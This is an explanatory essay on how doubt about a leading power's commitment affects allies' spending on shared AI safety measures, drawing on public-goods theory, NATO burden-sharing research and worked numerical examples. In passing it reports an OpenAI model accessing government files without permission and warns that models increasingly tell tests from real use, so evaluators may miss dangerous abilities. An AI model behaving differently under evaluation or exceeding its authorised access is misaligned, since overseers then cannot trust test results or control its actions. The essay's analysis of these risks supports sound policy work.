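# Doubt about the leader's commitment and under-investment in shared AI safety measures

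## What are shared AI safety measures, and whose commitment is in doubt?

In October 2026 the British government was deciding how much to spend on testing AI models that American companies build. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, before their release where it can. These tests protect the public mainly when somebody acts on the results. The developer can repair the model or hold it back, and the American government can press it to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot even compel a company to hand over a model for testing. Ministers still announced a further £120 million for the institute on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

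They did this a few weeks after finding out how much depended on Washington. In September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The testers got their access back after 17 days. When Bloomberg asked how durable the new arrangement was, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident that the tests would go ahead. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* also quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

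Some of what the institute learns is useful to Britain whatever the Americans do. If the government knows that a new model can break into a certain kind of system, it can patch its own. The rest of the value depends on what the Americans decide. Other governments and companies face the same difficulty when they consider a shared safety measure, which is something one party pays for or gives up that lowers AI risk for others too. They have to guess whether the most powerful party will do its part.

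### Public goods and free-riding

A benefit is a public good when its provider cannot exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. A satellite network is instead a club good, because one person's use leaves no less for others but the operator can exclude those who do not pay. A party free-rides when it contributes less because it expects others to provide the shared benefit anyway.

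A made-up example shows why this leads countries to do too little. Suppose a test costs 10 and brings a benefit of 4 to each of five countries. Together they gain 20, so the test is worth having. But any country that pays for it alone loses 6, and each would do best if another paid. If one of the five instead stands to gain 12, it will pay for the test by itself, and the other four will benefit without paying.

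*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several Chinese institutions, among others, concludes that AI safety is partly a public good. A low risk of AI catastrophe is fully a public good, but many of the tools that produce it are not, because their owners can withhold them. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies and states to underinvest, since those who pay for safety share its benefits with everyone. They argue from theory and from analogy with climate, nuclear safety and health. They did not measure what anyone spends, and they present the paper as a research agenda.

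### Who pays for each measure, and who gains

Evaluations test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Taxpayers fund the British evaluations, and developers provide access to their models. If a developer fixes a fault that the testers found, every user of the model benefits, in any country, and nobody can withhold that benefit. But testers can keep their findings to themselves, and a developer or its government can refuse to allow testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Its testing software, Inspect, comes closest to a pure public good because the institute gives the code away. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

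The value of such tests has become less certain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

Safety research aims to make models behave as their makers intend and to understand what goes on inside them. The engineers and chips it needs are scarce, and those working on one project cannot serve another at the same time. A company can protect a new technique for a while through intellectual property rights, but Blomquist and colleagues expect the knowledge to reach the whole field eventually, partly because AI researchers habitually post their papers and code. A company may therefore be reluctant to pay for work that its competitors will also use.

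They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which a method for seeing inside a model may also help somebody build a riskier application of it. They think monitoring tools, test protocols and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capabilities work, but research on alignment and on supervising very capable systems is not. A state that worries about a rival's AI therefore has a reason to withhold its alignment research from other countries, even where publishing it would make everyone safer.

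Funders can also pay for research in kind. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory for biological threats, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. These credits presumably cost OpenAI and Anthropic much less than their face value, so the companies' share of the real cost is smaller than it looks.

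When an AI system breaks into a network or escapes its controls, an incident report lets others who run similar systems look for the same fault. Whoever makes the report faces embarrassment, legal exposure and perhaps lost customers. Everyone can learn from a public report, but one that circulates only within a closed group is a club good, which doesn't benefit outsiders. In Britain, a duty to report incidents was still a proposal in October 2026. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that ministers were only considering it, and that the duty might fall on operators of essential services that suffer an attack and leave out the AI companies. That would put the burden of reporting on the party that probably knows least about the cause.

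A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's supervision. The developer pays to guard them because they are among its most valuable property. But a theft may harm the developer far less than it harms the people the thief later attacks, so the developer will tend to spend less on security than the rest of the world would like. Nobody can exclude outsiders from this protection. It is also only as good as the security of the least careful holder of a comparable model, since guarding four companies well helps little if a thief can take the same capability from a fifth. Blomquist and colleagues call such problems "weakest link" problems and compare them to disease surveillance, where a gap in one country exposes the others. They contrast them with "single best-shot" problems, such as finding a way to prove that a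 system is safe, where one success can benefit everybody.

Restraint means training a model later or not at all, or releasing it to fewer people. Google said it would limit a new Gemini model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The developer gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, while the whole world benefits from the lower risk. A rival that does not hold back shares that benefit and also picks up the customers. An ally without such models can contribute less to restraint than to any other shared safety measure. Britain can pay for tests and publish research, but it can only ask an American developer to delay a model, as Narayan did in October when he told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

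### Leaders and allies

Among allied states, the leader in AI is the one whose capabilities and conduct most affect the common risk, which is the United States. Britain might be considered the leader if spending on public testing were the only measure, because NDTV Profit describes its institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so they are subject first to American law and pressure. Washington can also influence who else can examine their models. A senior official told Politico that the September request was made "because they're American companies", a quote repeated in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available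 only to a set of American organisations.

The United States is also a source of the danger, through its companies. In September the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A military protector usually protects its allies from someone else's weapons, but in AI the allies depend on the country whose own companies make the systems they fear. An ally's spending may therefore do a lot of good or almost none, depending on what the US government and a few firms decide.

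Arguably, this should worry allies less than it does. The United States would suffer if its models failed badly, so it may pay for safety out of self-interest, like the country in the example that gains 12. Blomquist and colleagues allow for this, using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for those who gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. But they caution that great powers acting alone may drive each other into a faster race, and that describing AI safety as everybody's responsibility may let the leading states and developers off too lightly.

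An ally is a state or developer that has joined the leader in a shared safety effort, whether or not a treaty binds them. Allies include Britain and countries such as France and Japan, which have set up their own institutes.

The terms "leader" and "allies" fit developers less neatly. The leader is the company whose models are the most capable and whose releases the others feel they must respond to, and that position can change hands within months. Its allies are the companies that have made similar safety promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a framework for managing severe risks in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary. These companies compete for the same customers, so each has more to lose from keeping a promise that another breaks. However, a government could enforce a company's promises, while no higher authority could enforce those of the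 United States.

### What an ally may doubt

Commitment doubt is an ally's belief that the leader may not do what it has promised. The belief can rest on quite different grounds.

Allies may doubt the leader's commitment to shared safety measures. Business Standard reports that President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and they may conclude from this that Washington will not act on what foreign testers find. Asked at a press conference in October whether British safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the Americans, Narayan said that Britain would go further than its partners where public safety required it, according to LBC. A minister's public answer does not settle what the Treasury will fund in a few years.

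A leader may be willing to commit and still lack the power to bind its successors or its companies. An arrangement that depends on one administration's discretion can end with that administration, or sooner. Britain lost and regained access to American models within a single autumn. The institute's access to models also depends on the companies' goodwill, so even a friendly White House may promise conduct it does not control. The head of an AI company is in a similar position if the board or investors can later overrule a promise to hold a model back.

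Another doubt is whether anyone can verify the leader's compliance. Blomquist and colleagues list verification among the obstacles to cooperation, and they also discuss "safety-washing", which means describing capabilities work as safety work. An ally cannot tell from the size of an American safety budget what the money bought. If models behave differently when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report* warns, even an honest developer may be unable to show that it has kept its commitments.

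These doubts call for different remedies. Inspections can reduce doubt about compliance, and legislation can make it harder for a successor to walk away, but neither helps much with a leader that does not want to act. One event may raise several doubts at once. The official whom Mint cites said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before it shared the models with partners. A British minister who trusts the United States could see this as a decision about the order of access, while a less trusting one could see it as a warning about how the United States would treat its partners next time.

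### The claim to be tested

When allies doubt that the leader will keep its safety commitments, they invest less in shared safety measures. This adds to the underinvestment that free-riding already causes.

That hypothesis combines ideas from the economics of public goods, research on military alliances, laboratory experiments on how people follow a leader, and studies of cooperation on climate and health. Most of this work is not about AI. The closest remark in Blomquist and colleagues is that states may hesitate to invest in safety when they fear that strategic competitors are putting the same resources into offensive AI. The hypothesis applies that fear to a partner instead of a rival.

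The invented numbers help separate doubt from free-riding. Suppose the country that gains 12 from a test costing 10 gets that gain only if the leader acts on the results. On average, the test is then worth paying for only if the country thinks the chance of that is above 10/12, or about 83%. A free-rider also keeps its money, but because it is confident that the leader will provide the benefit anyway. Reassurance from the leader should therefore raise the doubter's contribution and, if anything, lower the free-rider's. The example assumes that the ally's effort is useless without the leader's. If the ally's effort can replace the leader's, doubt may well increase it.

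Britain's £120 million is some evidence against the claim, since it came after the September request. But access had returned by then, and several incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models had given ministers other reasons to spend. Nobody knows how much Britain would have spent if ministers had never had cause to doubt Washington.

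## How do military allies share costs, and what do they do when they doubt their protector?

Governments have faced the same problem in military alliances for much longer. The United States has protected allies in Europe and Asia since the early Cold War, and its officials have regularly complained that they spend too little on their own defence. Several presidents have threatened to bring American troops home. Most governments publish a defence budget, so researchers can compare what the allies spent with how far they could rely on the United States. This comparison is much harder for AI safety.

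### Why the largest ally pays the most

The theory began with a puzzle about NATO, the alliance founded in 1949 by the United States and its partners to defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. The European members were closer to the front line than the United States and less able to defend themselves alone, yet most of them spent a smaller share of their income on defence. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explained this by treating defence as a public good within the alliance, without assuming that Americans were more generous. Forces that deter an attack on any member protect every member. Each government buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that government. It takes into account the protection it already gets from its allies' forces, but ignores the benefit its own forces bring to them.

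Suppose an alliance has a leader and one ally. A unit of defence costs 1, and a total of G units is worth v·ln(G) to a country. One more unit is worth v/G, so each unit adds less than the one before. Let v be 10 for the leader, which has more to protect, and 4 for the ally.

On its own, the leader would buy until 10/G = 1, which gives 10 units, and the ally would buy 4. In the alliance, once the leader has bought 10, another unit is worth 4/10 = 0.4 to the ally but costs 1, so the ally buys nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser reach the same result with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Ten units is too few, because a further unit would benefit both countries. They would do best together by buying until (10 + 4)/G = 1, which gives 14.

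Suppose the ally expects the leader to supply only 2, perhaps because a new president cares less about the alliance. The next unit is worth 4/2 = 2 to the ally, so it buys until the total reaches 4. Doubt has raised the ally's effort from nothing to 2, but the total has fallen from 10 to 4. The original free-riding left the two countries' combined benefits minus costs about 0.7 below the best outcome, and the leader's failure lowers them by another 6.8. Those figures depend on invented values, but in this model the ally never makes up the whole loss, because it buys only what it wants for itself.

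The ally may not respond to a smaller cut by the leader. If the leader goes from 10 units to 5, another unit is worth 0.8 to the ally, still less than the unit costs.

The ally also usually can't be certain what the leader will do. Suppose it must decide how much to buy before it knows whether the leader will supply 10 units or 2. It buys nothing unless it thinks the chance of getting 10 is below 62.5%, and at even odds it buys about half a unit. If the leader then supplies only 2, the two countries have about 2.5 units between them. Had the ally known, it would have bought enough to bring the total to 4.

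Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 NATO members in 1964, expecting the countries with the largest economies to devote the largest shares of income to defence. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%, and the rank correlation between economy size and defence share across all 14 was 0.49, where 1 would be an exact match. This is fairly modest support from a small sample. The American budget also paid for commitments outside NATO, so some of the gap had little to do with European free-riding.

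They found the reverse pattern for NATO's shared pipelines and depots, where the smaller economies tended to pay more relative to their income. Each member paid an agreed percentage of any addition, which may explain the pattern, since a country that pays only part of the price has more reason to agree. However, the pipelines and depots were all in continental Europe and brought the host countries money, which would have made them attractive to those countries anyway.

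The theory also makes an exception for extreme danger, when a country fighting for its survival may use an ally's help to win sooner instead of reducing its own effort. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces joined in growing numbers.

### What else a defence budget buys

Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 allies but spent the second-highest share of its income on defence, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war outside NATO's remit. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that military forces often bring such purely national benefits. Later economists built this into the joint-product model, in which one defence budget pays for some protection for all the allies and some benefits for the spending country alone.

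In the example, a further unit of defence was worth 0.4 to the ally when the leader supplied 10. If that unit also helps the ally police its own coast, and this is worth 0.7, the total value is 1.1, which is enough for the ally to buy it. A country with enough needs of its own will therefore maintain forces no matter how reliable its protector is.

Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from this that allies who distrust each other may keep larger forces than allies who agree about everything, because they are also arming for quarrels among themselves. But they coordinate less well. Doubt about the protector's commitment could similarly raise an ally's defence budget without adding much that the other allies can use.

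### Abandonment and entrapment

The economic model mostly leaves out promises. The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that any state with an ally fears being abandoned when war comes, and also fears being trapped in a war it did not want because its ally took a risk. Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. An ally that ties itself closely to its protector, for instance by joining the protector's wars, becomes harder to abandon but easier to drag into the next war.

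Fear of abandonment can lead an ally to spend more, either to build its own forces in case the protector fails, which is hedging, or to please the protector so that it stays. West Germany often did the latter. In agreements made every two years from 1961 to 1967, it bought American military equipment, which was presumably useful in itself, to offset the cost of keeping American troops in the country. Blankenship (2020) describes how Washington threatened to withdraw troops when it made its requests, but also assured the Germans that at least six divisions would remain if they complied. In 1973 Congress made such payments a condition of American troop levels.

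Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected threats of this kind to fail more often. The leader loses if an enemy overruns its ally, so a threat to stand aside is hard to believe. They also thought that signing a treaty weakened the larger country's position, because it had then already given up its strongest bargaining tool. In their view, the smaller ally usually does better in such negotiations. This argument is less reassuring to an ally that suspects the leader no longer cares what happens to it.

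### Do reassured allies spend less?

If allies use a protector's forces in place of their own, those with the most reason to trust it should spend the least on defence. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, tested this with about 5,300 yearly observations of states other than the major powers, from 1960 to 2010. They recorded whether each state had a defence pact with the United States, and built a single score of American support from six kinds of behaviour, including leaders' visits, joint exercises, arms transfers and troop deployments. They controlled for each state's wealth, population, form of government, conflicts and hostile neighbours.

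A pact alone made almost no difference to spending. But when American support was strong, at the 90th percentile of the score, a state with a pact spent about 0.9% of GDP less than a comparable state without one. The result hardly changed when DiGiuseppe and Shea left out NATO members. It also held when they tested each of the six kinds of support separately, except for the stationing of nuclear weapons.

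This result does not directly show that allies cut their budgets because American support reassured them. The comparison is with states outside the alliance that received equally strong American support. Those states spent more as support increased, presumably because the United States pays attention to countries in danger. Judging by the published coefficients, allies with strong support spent about as much as allies with weak support, or slightly more. The result therefore fits the theory if danger would otherwise have raised the reassured allies' budgets too, which seems plausible.

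DiGiuseppe and Shea also found lower military spending among the rivals of well-supported allies. If American support deters those rivals from arming, withdrawing it may lead both sides to spend more and could leave the ally no safer.

Research on American troops abroad is inconclusive too. Several studies reviewed by DiGiuseppe and Shea found that countries hosting them spend less on their militaries. Blankenship (2025), in *Achieving burden-sharing*, accepts that alliances and troop deployments may reduce allied spending somewhat, but notes that not all studies agree. Some researchers find that alliances and national forces grow together, possibly because a government arms to show its partners that it is serious.

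Free-riding may not be the reason a country that hosts American troops spends little on defence. An article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, draws on a survey experiment in Germany and more than 25 years of opinion surveys, and reports that many people in host countries do not feel protected by the troops. Those people are unlikely to be relying on American protection, though the ministers who set budgets might be. *Is European NATO Really Free-riding* offers the simpler explanation that Europeans felt less threatened. Many allies, especially the newer ones, increased their efforts after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

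### How people respond to threats of abandonment

Because many things affect a defence budget at once, some researchers use survey experiments, in which they give people different texts at random and then ask everyone the same questions. Blankenship cites one he ran in Poland and Germany. Threats that the United States would abandon its allies increased public support for higher military spending, but criticising countries for paying too little did not.

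He also found that assurances of American protection did not reduce support for spending. A simple free-riding theory predicts that they would, because people who feel safe see less need to pay. Threats raised support at least as much when accompanied by an assurance, so people seem to respond best to a threat when they still believe that the Americans would otherwise protect them.

A week before the 2024 US presidential election, another team surveyed 2,973 people in Britain, Germany and Sweden. Some read that polls suggested Donald Trump would win, and that he had said he would encourage Russia to do as it liked to allies that missed their spending target. Others read that Kamala Harris was likely to win and had called her commitment to NATO ironclad. A control group read neither text.

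On a 100-point scale, support for higher defence spending was 2.9 points greater among people who read about Trump than among those who read about Harris. The difference was 5.7 points in Germany and too small to distinguish from chance in Sweden. In Britain, both texts increased support by similar amounts.

Europeans who had read about Trump became slightly more willing to pay for defence, and were also 3.9 points more favourable than the control group to making defence decisions without consulting other countries. Their support for cooperation in NATO was 2.1 points lower than in the Harris group, although this result was statistically weaker and came mainly from Britain. Support for defence cooperation in the European Union hardly changed.

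These effects are small, and nobody in the survey had to accept higher taxes or worse hospitals in return for the larger budget. The texts also differed in more than the American promise, so some people may have been reacting to Trump rather than to the promise.

Acquiring nuclear weapons is a more drastic form of hedging. In a survey of foreign policy elites in sixteen European NATO members, published in 2025, a threat to abandon allies unless they spent more on defence modestly increased support for acquiring them. An unconditional signal of reduced commitment, such as a withdrawal of American troops, increased support more. Respondents may have thought that an ally could keep its protector by spending more, but would have to defend itself after a withdrawal. Support among elites in a survey does not show that a government would build a nuclear weapon.

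### When allies hold back

Threats have also worked on governments, according to Blankenship, but only when the ally thinks the United States might really leave, has a lot to lose if that happens, and trusts the Americans to stay once it has done what they ask. He considers the potential loss more important than the likelihood, because even a small chance of abandonment frightens a country that shares a land border with a much stronger enemy.

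His examples come mostly from the Cold War. In the early 1970s, President Nixon told NATO officials that more European effort would help him resist calls in Congress to withdraw troops, and West Germany in particular increased its spending. After the United States withdrew a division from South Korea in 1971 and threatened to withdraw more, South Korea moved towards self-reliance. A few years later, President Carter promised to remove American ground forces from the country. Opposition in Washington defeated his plan, but the South Koreans had been worried enough to increase their defence spending substantially.

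In the worked example, doubt could only raise the ally's effort or leave it at zero, but Blankenship describes conditions in which doubt might lower it. If an ally believes that the Americans want to leave and are only waiting until it can defend itself, it has a reason to stay weak. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought that talk of withdrawals made allies reluctant to build up their forces, in case doing so justified further American departures. An ally may also refuse a demand because it expects a larger one to follow.

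There is less evidence for this stalling than for the ordinary response to a threat. Kissinger's remark comes from his memoirs of years when, by Blankenship's account, West Germany was increasing its spending. Perhaps the Germans had some wish to stall, but their fear of the Soviet army was stronger. Stalling also makes most sense while the leader is still deciding whether to leave, because the ally gains nothing by being weak once the leader has gone.

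An ally might also give up because it thinks its own efforts are futile. Olson and Zeckhauser considered in a footnote whether a small country might spend nothing on defense because no army it could raise alone would stop its enemy, whereas in an alliance its forces might make the difference between defeat and victory. They thought this unlikely, because even a small army makes an invasion harder and may deter the attacker. Their argument applies less well to a contribution that is useless unless the leader also acts, as some AI safety tests may be.

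### Why a protector may want dependent allies

Blankenship (2024), in *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing*, argues that American governments have often been ambivalent about wanting their allies to do more. Allies that depend on American protection have reason to host American bases, join in sanctions and support American foreign policy generally. An ally that can defend itself has less reason to do these things when it disagrees.

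France was the awkward ally. It had strong conventional forces and its own nuclear weapons, and it was some distance from NATO's main adversaries. In the 1960s it left the alliance's military command and put pressure on the dollar by exchanging its dollar reserves for gold.

American officials have repeatedly called for a stronger Europe and then objected to European plans for one. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright opposed any European initiative that would separate Europe from NATO or duplicate its work. In 2000 the defence secretary, William Cohen, warned that a European Union caucus inside the alliance could turn NATO into "a relic of the past". Some objections were commercial. In 2019 the Trump administration complained that the European Union's planned joint defence projects would limit the participation of outside companies, and threatened to restrict European firms' access to the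 American market.

If Blankenship is right, American governments accepted some of the low allied spending that Americans call free-riding in exchange for influence. The argument probably explains American behaviour towards France and Germany better than towards smaller allies next to a powerful enemy. Poland, for example, can become much stronger and still need the United States. In his 2025 paper, Blankenship adds that shared interests and access to the huge American market would preserve some of Washington's influence even over allies that could defend themselves.

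*What Allies Want*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that Europeans could prompt the United States to disengage either by contributing too little or by giving the impression that they no longer need or want its help. It recommends that they build forces that add to American protection without replacing it, and keep saying that they want the Americans to stay. An ally that takes this advice will take some care over what it buys and how it explains its reasons to voters.

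### NATO's new spending target

At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035, up from a previous target of 2%. The Loop's *What Americans really think when European allies don’t cooperate* puts the increase at $1.9 trillion a year across the alliance and says European leaders agreed largely to satisfy American demands. If they agreed because they feared abandonment, this would be by far the biggest example of doubt leading allies to contribute more.

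But even a government with complete faith in Washington had good reason to rearm after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Many allies had also begun to spend more after 2014, before Trump was first elected. American presidents had been complaining about allied spending for decades by then, and *Transatlantic Shakedown*, which compares presidents' public criticism with several categories of allied spending, gives little reason to think that such criticism works. Fear of Russia and doubt about America probably reinforce each other, since losing a protector matters more when the enemy is dangerous. It is therefore very hard to say how much of the increase each caused. The 5% is also only a promise so far, and in many countries a later government will have to pay for it.

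It is also unclear how much of the new money will benefit the alliance as a whole. To measure this, Hildebrandt (1990), in *Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities*, suggested counting only the part of a country's contribution that spills over to other members, and dividing it by the country's income plus the spillovers it receives from them.

An invented country with an income of 100 spends 2 on defence, of which 1 benefits its allies, and receives benefits worth 4 from their efforts. Its burden is 2% by the usual measure and 1/104, or just under 1%, by Hildebrandt's. If it raises its spending to 5 and the extra money benefits only itself, the usual measure rises to 5% and Hildebrandt's does not change. If half of the extra money benefits its allies, Hildebrandt's measure rises to 2.4%.

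Deciding what counts as a spillover is difficult when the same forces protect both their own country and its allies. A Polish tank brigade defends Poland and also stands between Russia and Germany. Air defences around a western capital do less for the neighbours, although they may help to deter an attack on the alliance. A target set as a percentage of GDP counts spending on both equally.

The defence of the Baltic states is probably the test of whether Western European countries will invest in protecting their allies. Blankenship (2024) thought the larger European countries could produce enough military power to deter a general Russian offensive, but doubted they would invest enough to protect NATO's members on the Russian border. Those members need forces that can reach them quickly, and allied governments willing to send those forces. Germany or France could meet the 5% spending target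 without having such forces or being willing to send them.

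## When does doubt about the leader lower an ally's effort, and when does it raise it?

Whether doubt about the leader raises or lowers an ally's effort depends mostly on how that effort combines with the leader's. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model of alliances, doubt can only raise an ally's effort or leave it at zero, because the ally's forces can partly replace the leader's. A German brigade, for example, can do some of the work of an American brigade that never arrives. In much AI safety work, an ally can't replace the leader's effort this way, so doubt may lower its own. Britain cannot repair an American company's model or postpone its release, however much it spends.

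### How contributions add up

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone provided. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other kinds of public good. The smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets of a weakest-link good, while the largest determines it for a best-shot good.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's walls to illustrate how safety can depend on different builders' efforts. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' total effort, so does the city's safety. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on whoever builds that stretch. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters.

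In the earlier defence example, contributions were added together, so an ally that wanted 4 units in total bought only enough to make up the leader's shortfall. If protection depended on the smallest contribution (a weakest link), the ally would match the leader up to 4 units. It would buy nothing if the leader bought nothing, 2 units if the leader bought 2, and 4 if the leader bought 10.

Contributions are substitutes if one makes the other less necessary. This happens when safety depends on the sum of contributions, or only on the largest one (best shot), because a smaller effort then adds nothing. Contributions are complements if one makes the other more valuable, as when safety depends on the smallest one (weakest link).

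Hirshleifer showed that groups fall less far short of the right amount when the weakest contribution sets the level of a good than when total contributions do, and further short when only the best contribution counts. In the weakest-link case, a builder who neglects his stretch of a shared wall exposes his own house, so he can't rely on the others' work. In the best-shot case, only the highest wall matters, so everyone would like someone else to build it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this pattern in the laboratory. But their players moved in turn, and the second could see what the first had given, which removes most of the doubt that an ally faces.

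When the parties choose at the same time, Varian finds that a weakest-link good has a range of equilibria, which are situations where nobody gains by changing their own effort alone. They run from no effort up to the level at which the least interested party would stop. If everybody expects the others to do nothing, nobody has a reason to start. Varian thinks the highest equilibrium is the likely one because everyone prefers it, and he shows that the parties will reach it if one of them visibly moves first.

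Weakest-link goods are therefore the least vulnerable to free-riding and the most vulnerable to doubt. Good intentions may not be enough, because each party may be unsure what the effort costs the others. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analysed a weakest-link good whose providers know only their own costs. Their model also has several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient.

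### A worked example

Suppose a safety measure is worth 10 to an ally and costs it 4. The ally thinks the leader will do its part with probability *p*, and must decide before it finds out.

Doubt about the leader raises the ally's effort when either party's effort alone is enough, as with a free program that checks any model for a known flaw. If the leader writes the program, the ally gets the benefit of 10 without doing the work. The ally's own program matters only if the leader fails to write one, which has a chance of 1 − *p*. So the ally writes one when 10(1 − *p*) > 4, or when *p* is below 0.6.

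Other measures work only if both parties act. Suppose the leader and the ally hold equally dangerous models, and a thief needs to steal only one of them. Guarding the ally's copy is worth 10 if the leader guards its own, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the leader does so, the ally will guard its copy when 10*p* exceeds the cost of 4, so doubt lowers the ally's effort here by pushing *p* below 0.4.

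Restraint requires even more trust in the leader. Suppose both parties must delay a dangerous kind of model, and the ally's companies will lose customers worth 5 if the leader releases one anyway. On average, the ally gains 10*p*, pays 4, and loses another 5(1 − *p*), so it holds back when 15*p* > 9, or *p* > 0.6. An ally that puts the leader's reliability at 50% would guard its weights but not delay a release.

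Now suppose the delay works only if two other allies hold back as well. The ally thinks the leader and the other two allies are each 80% reliable. If their decisions are independent, all three hold back with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, which is below the required 0.6, so the ally stays out. It would have joined if the delay had depended only on the leader. With the other two allies still at 80%, it would join only if it thought the leader was at least about 94% reliable. The ally trusts the leader as much as it trusts the other two allies, but an observer might still blame its refusal on doubt about the leader.

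The allies' decisions may well depend on one another. If the other two always hold back when the leader does, the probability is 0.8 again and the ally joins. But then a loss of confidence in the leader also spreads among the allies. Each ally has to guess what the others think of the leader as well as what the leader will do, so a government that fully trusts Washington may still stay out because it believes Paris lacks that trust.

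Varian shows that if effort is a greater burden for some parties than for others, adding parties tends to make a system more reliable when reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups that succeed only if a required fraction of members accept the burden of taking part. As such a group grows, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how fast the required fraction falls.

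These difficulties affect plans for middle powers to influence the leader together. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed that these countries be ready to threaten critical digital infrastructure to gain that influence. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, objects that the plan has "no off-ramps" and would richly reward any member that defected. In terms of the example, the plan needs many parties, gives each a reason to be unreliable, and would leave any party acting alone much worse off.

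### Telling a doubter from a free-rider

*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) distinguishes two reasons why a selfish person might not contribute to a group effort. They can free-ride if the effort is going to succeed, and they would lose their contribution and be "suckered" if it is going to fail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI, separating the incentive to free-ride from a company's inability to make a believable promise without outside enforcement.

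The ally's average gain from contributing shows why reassurance affects these two motives differently. It is

*p* × (gain if the leader acts) + (1 − *p*) × (gain if the leader does not act).

As *p* rises, the ally's payoff when the leader acts gets more weight in this average. If the leader writes the testing program, an ally that also writes one wastes 4, and if the leader does not, the ally gains 6. Here the ally is a free-rider, and a more reliable leader makes it less willing to contribute. For guarding weights, the ally gains 6 if the leader acts and loses 4 otherwise. For delaying a release, it gains 6 or loses 9 in the same two cases. With both of these measures the ally is a doubter, and a more reliable leader makes it more willing to contribute.

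Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply the same kind of calculation to AI companies. They expect five things to make cooperation more likely: trust, a large gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting someone else's cooperation, and a bad result when nobody cooperates. In their footnotes, they make an exception for anti-coordination games, in which each party does best by doing the opposite of the other. In these games, more trust reduces cooperation, as it does with the testing program.

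Applying this test to an ally's total spending can hide the effect of doubt. Suppose *p* falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Because the leader probably won't guard its own weights, the ally stops guarding its weights and starts writing a testing program. Its total spending is 4 both before and after, although doubt has changed everything it buys.

A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would change nothing in the example, because it crosses no threshold. Allies may also have different thresholds, in which case they would drop out one after another as trust gradually fell.

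An event that shakes an ally's confidence in the leader may also make the danger look worse. If an American model breaks into foreign networks, the ally may lower *p* from 0.5 to 0.3 but raise the value of protection from 10 to 15. Guarding weights is then worth 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 on average, which still exceeds the cost, so the ally continues despite its greater doubt. Researchers studying NATO members' defence budgets after Russia's invasion of Ukraine face the same problem of separating the effect of doubt from the effect of fear.

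Doubt also matters less when an ally can wait to see what the leader does. Britain can probably postpone writing a patch until it knows whether an American company has repaired the fault, but if it postpones hiring and training a team of testers, it won't have the team when it needs one. Doubt should therefore reduce effort most on complementary measures that take years to prepare.

A leader may also gain from being doubted. In Varian's model, when the parties' efforts add together, whoever moves first can commit to doing nothing and leave the work to the other. This works if the first party doesn't value the result much more than the second does. In the example, if the leader convincingly refuses to write the testing program, the ally will write it. But the leader would gain nothing by refusing to guard its weights, because the ally would then stop guarding its own.

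### Which safety measures are substitutes?

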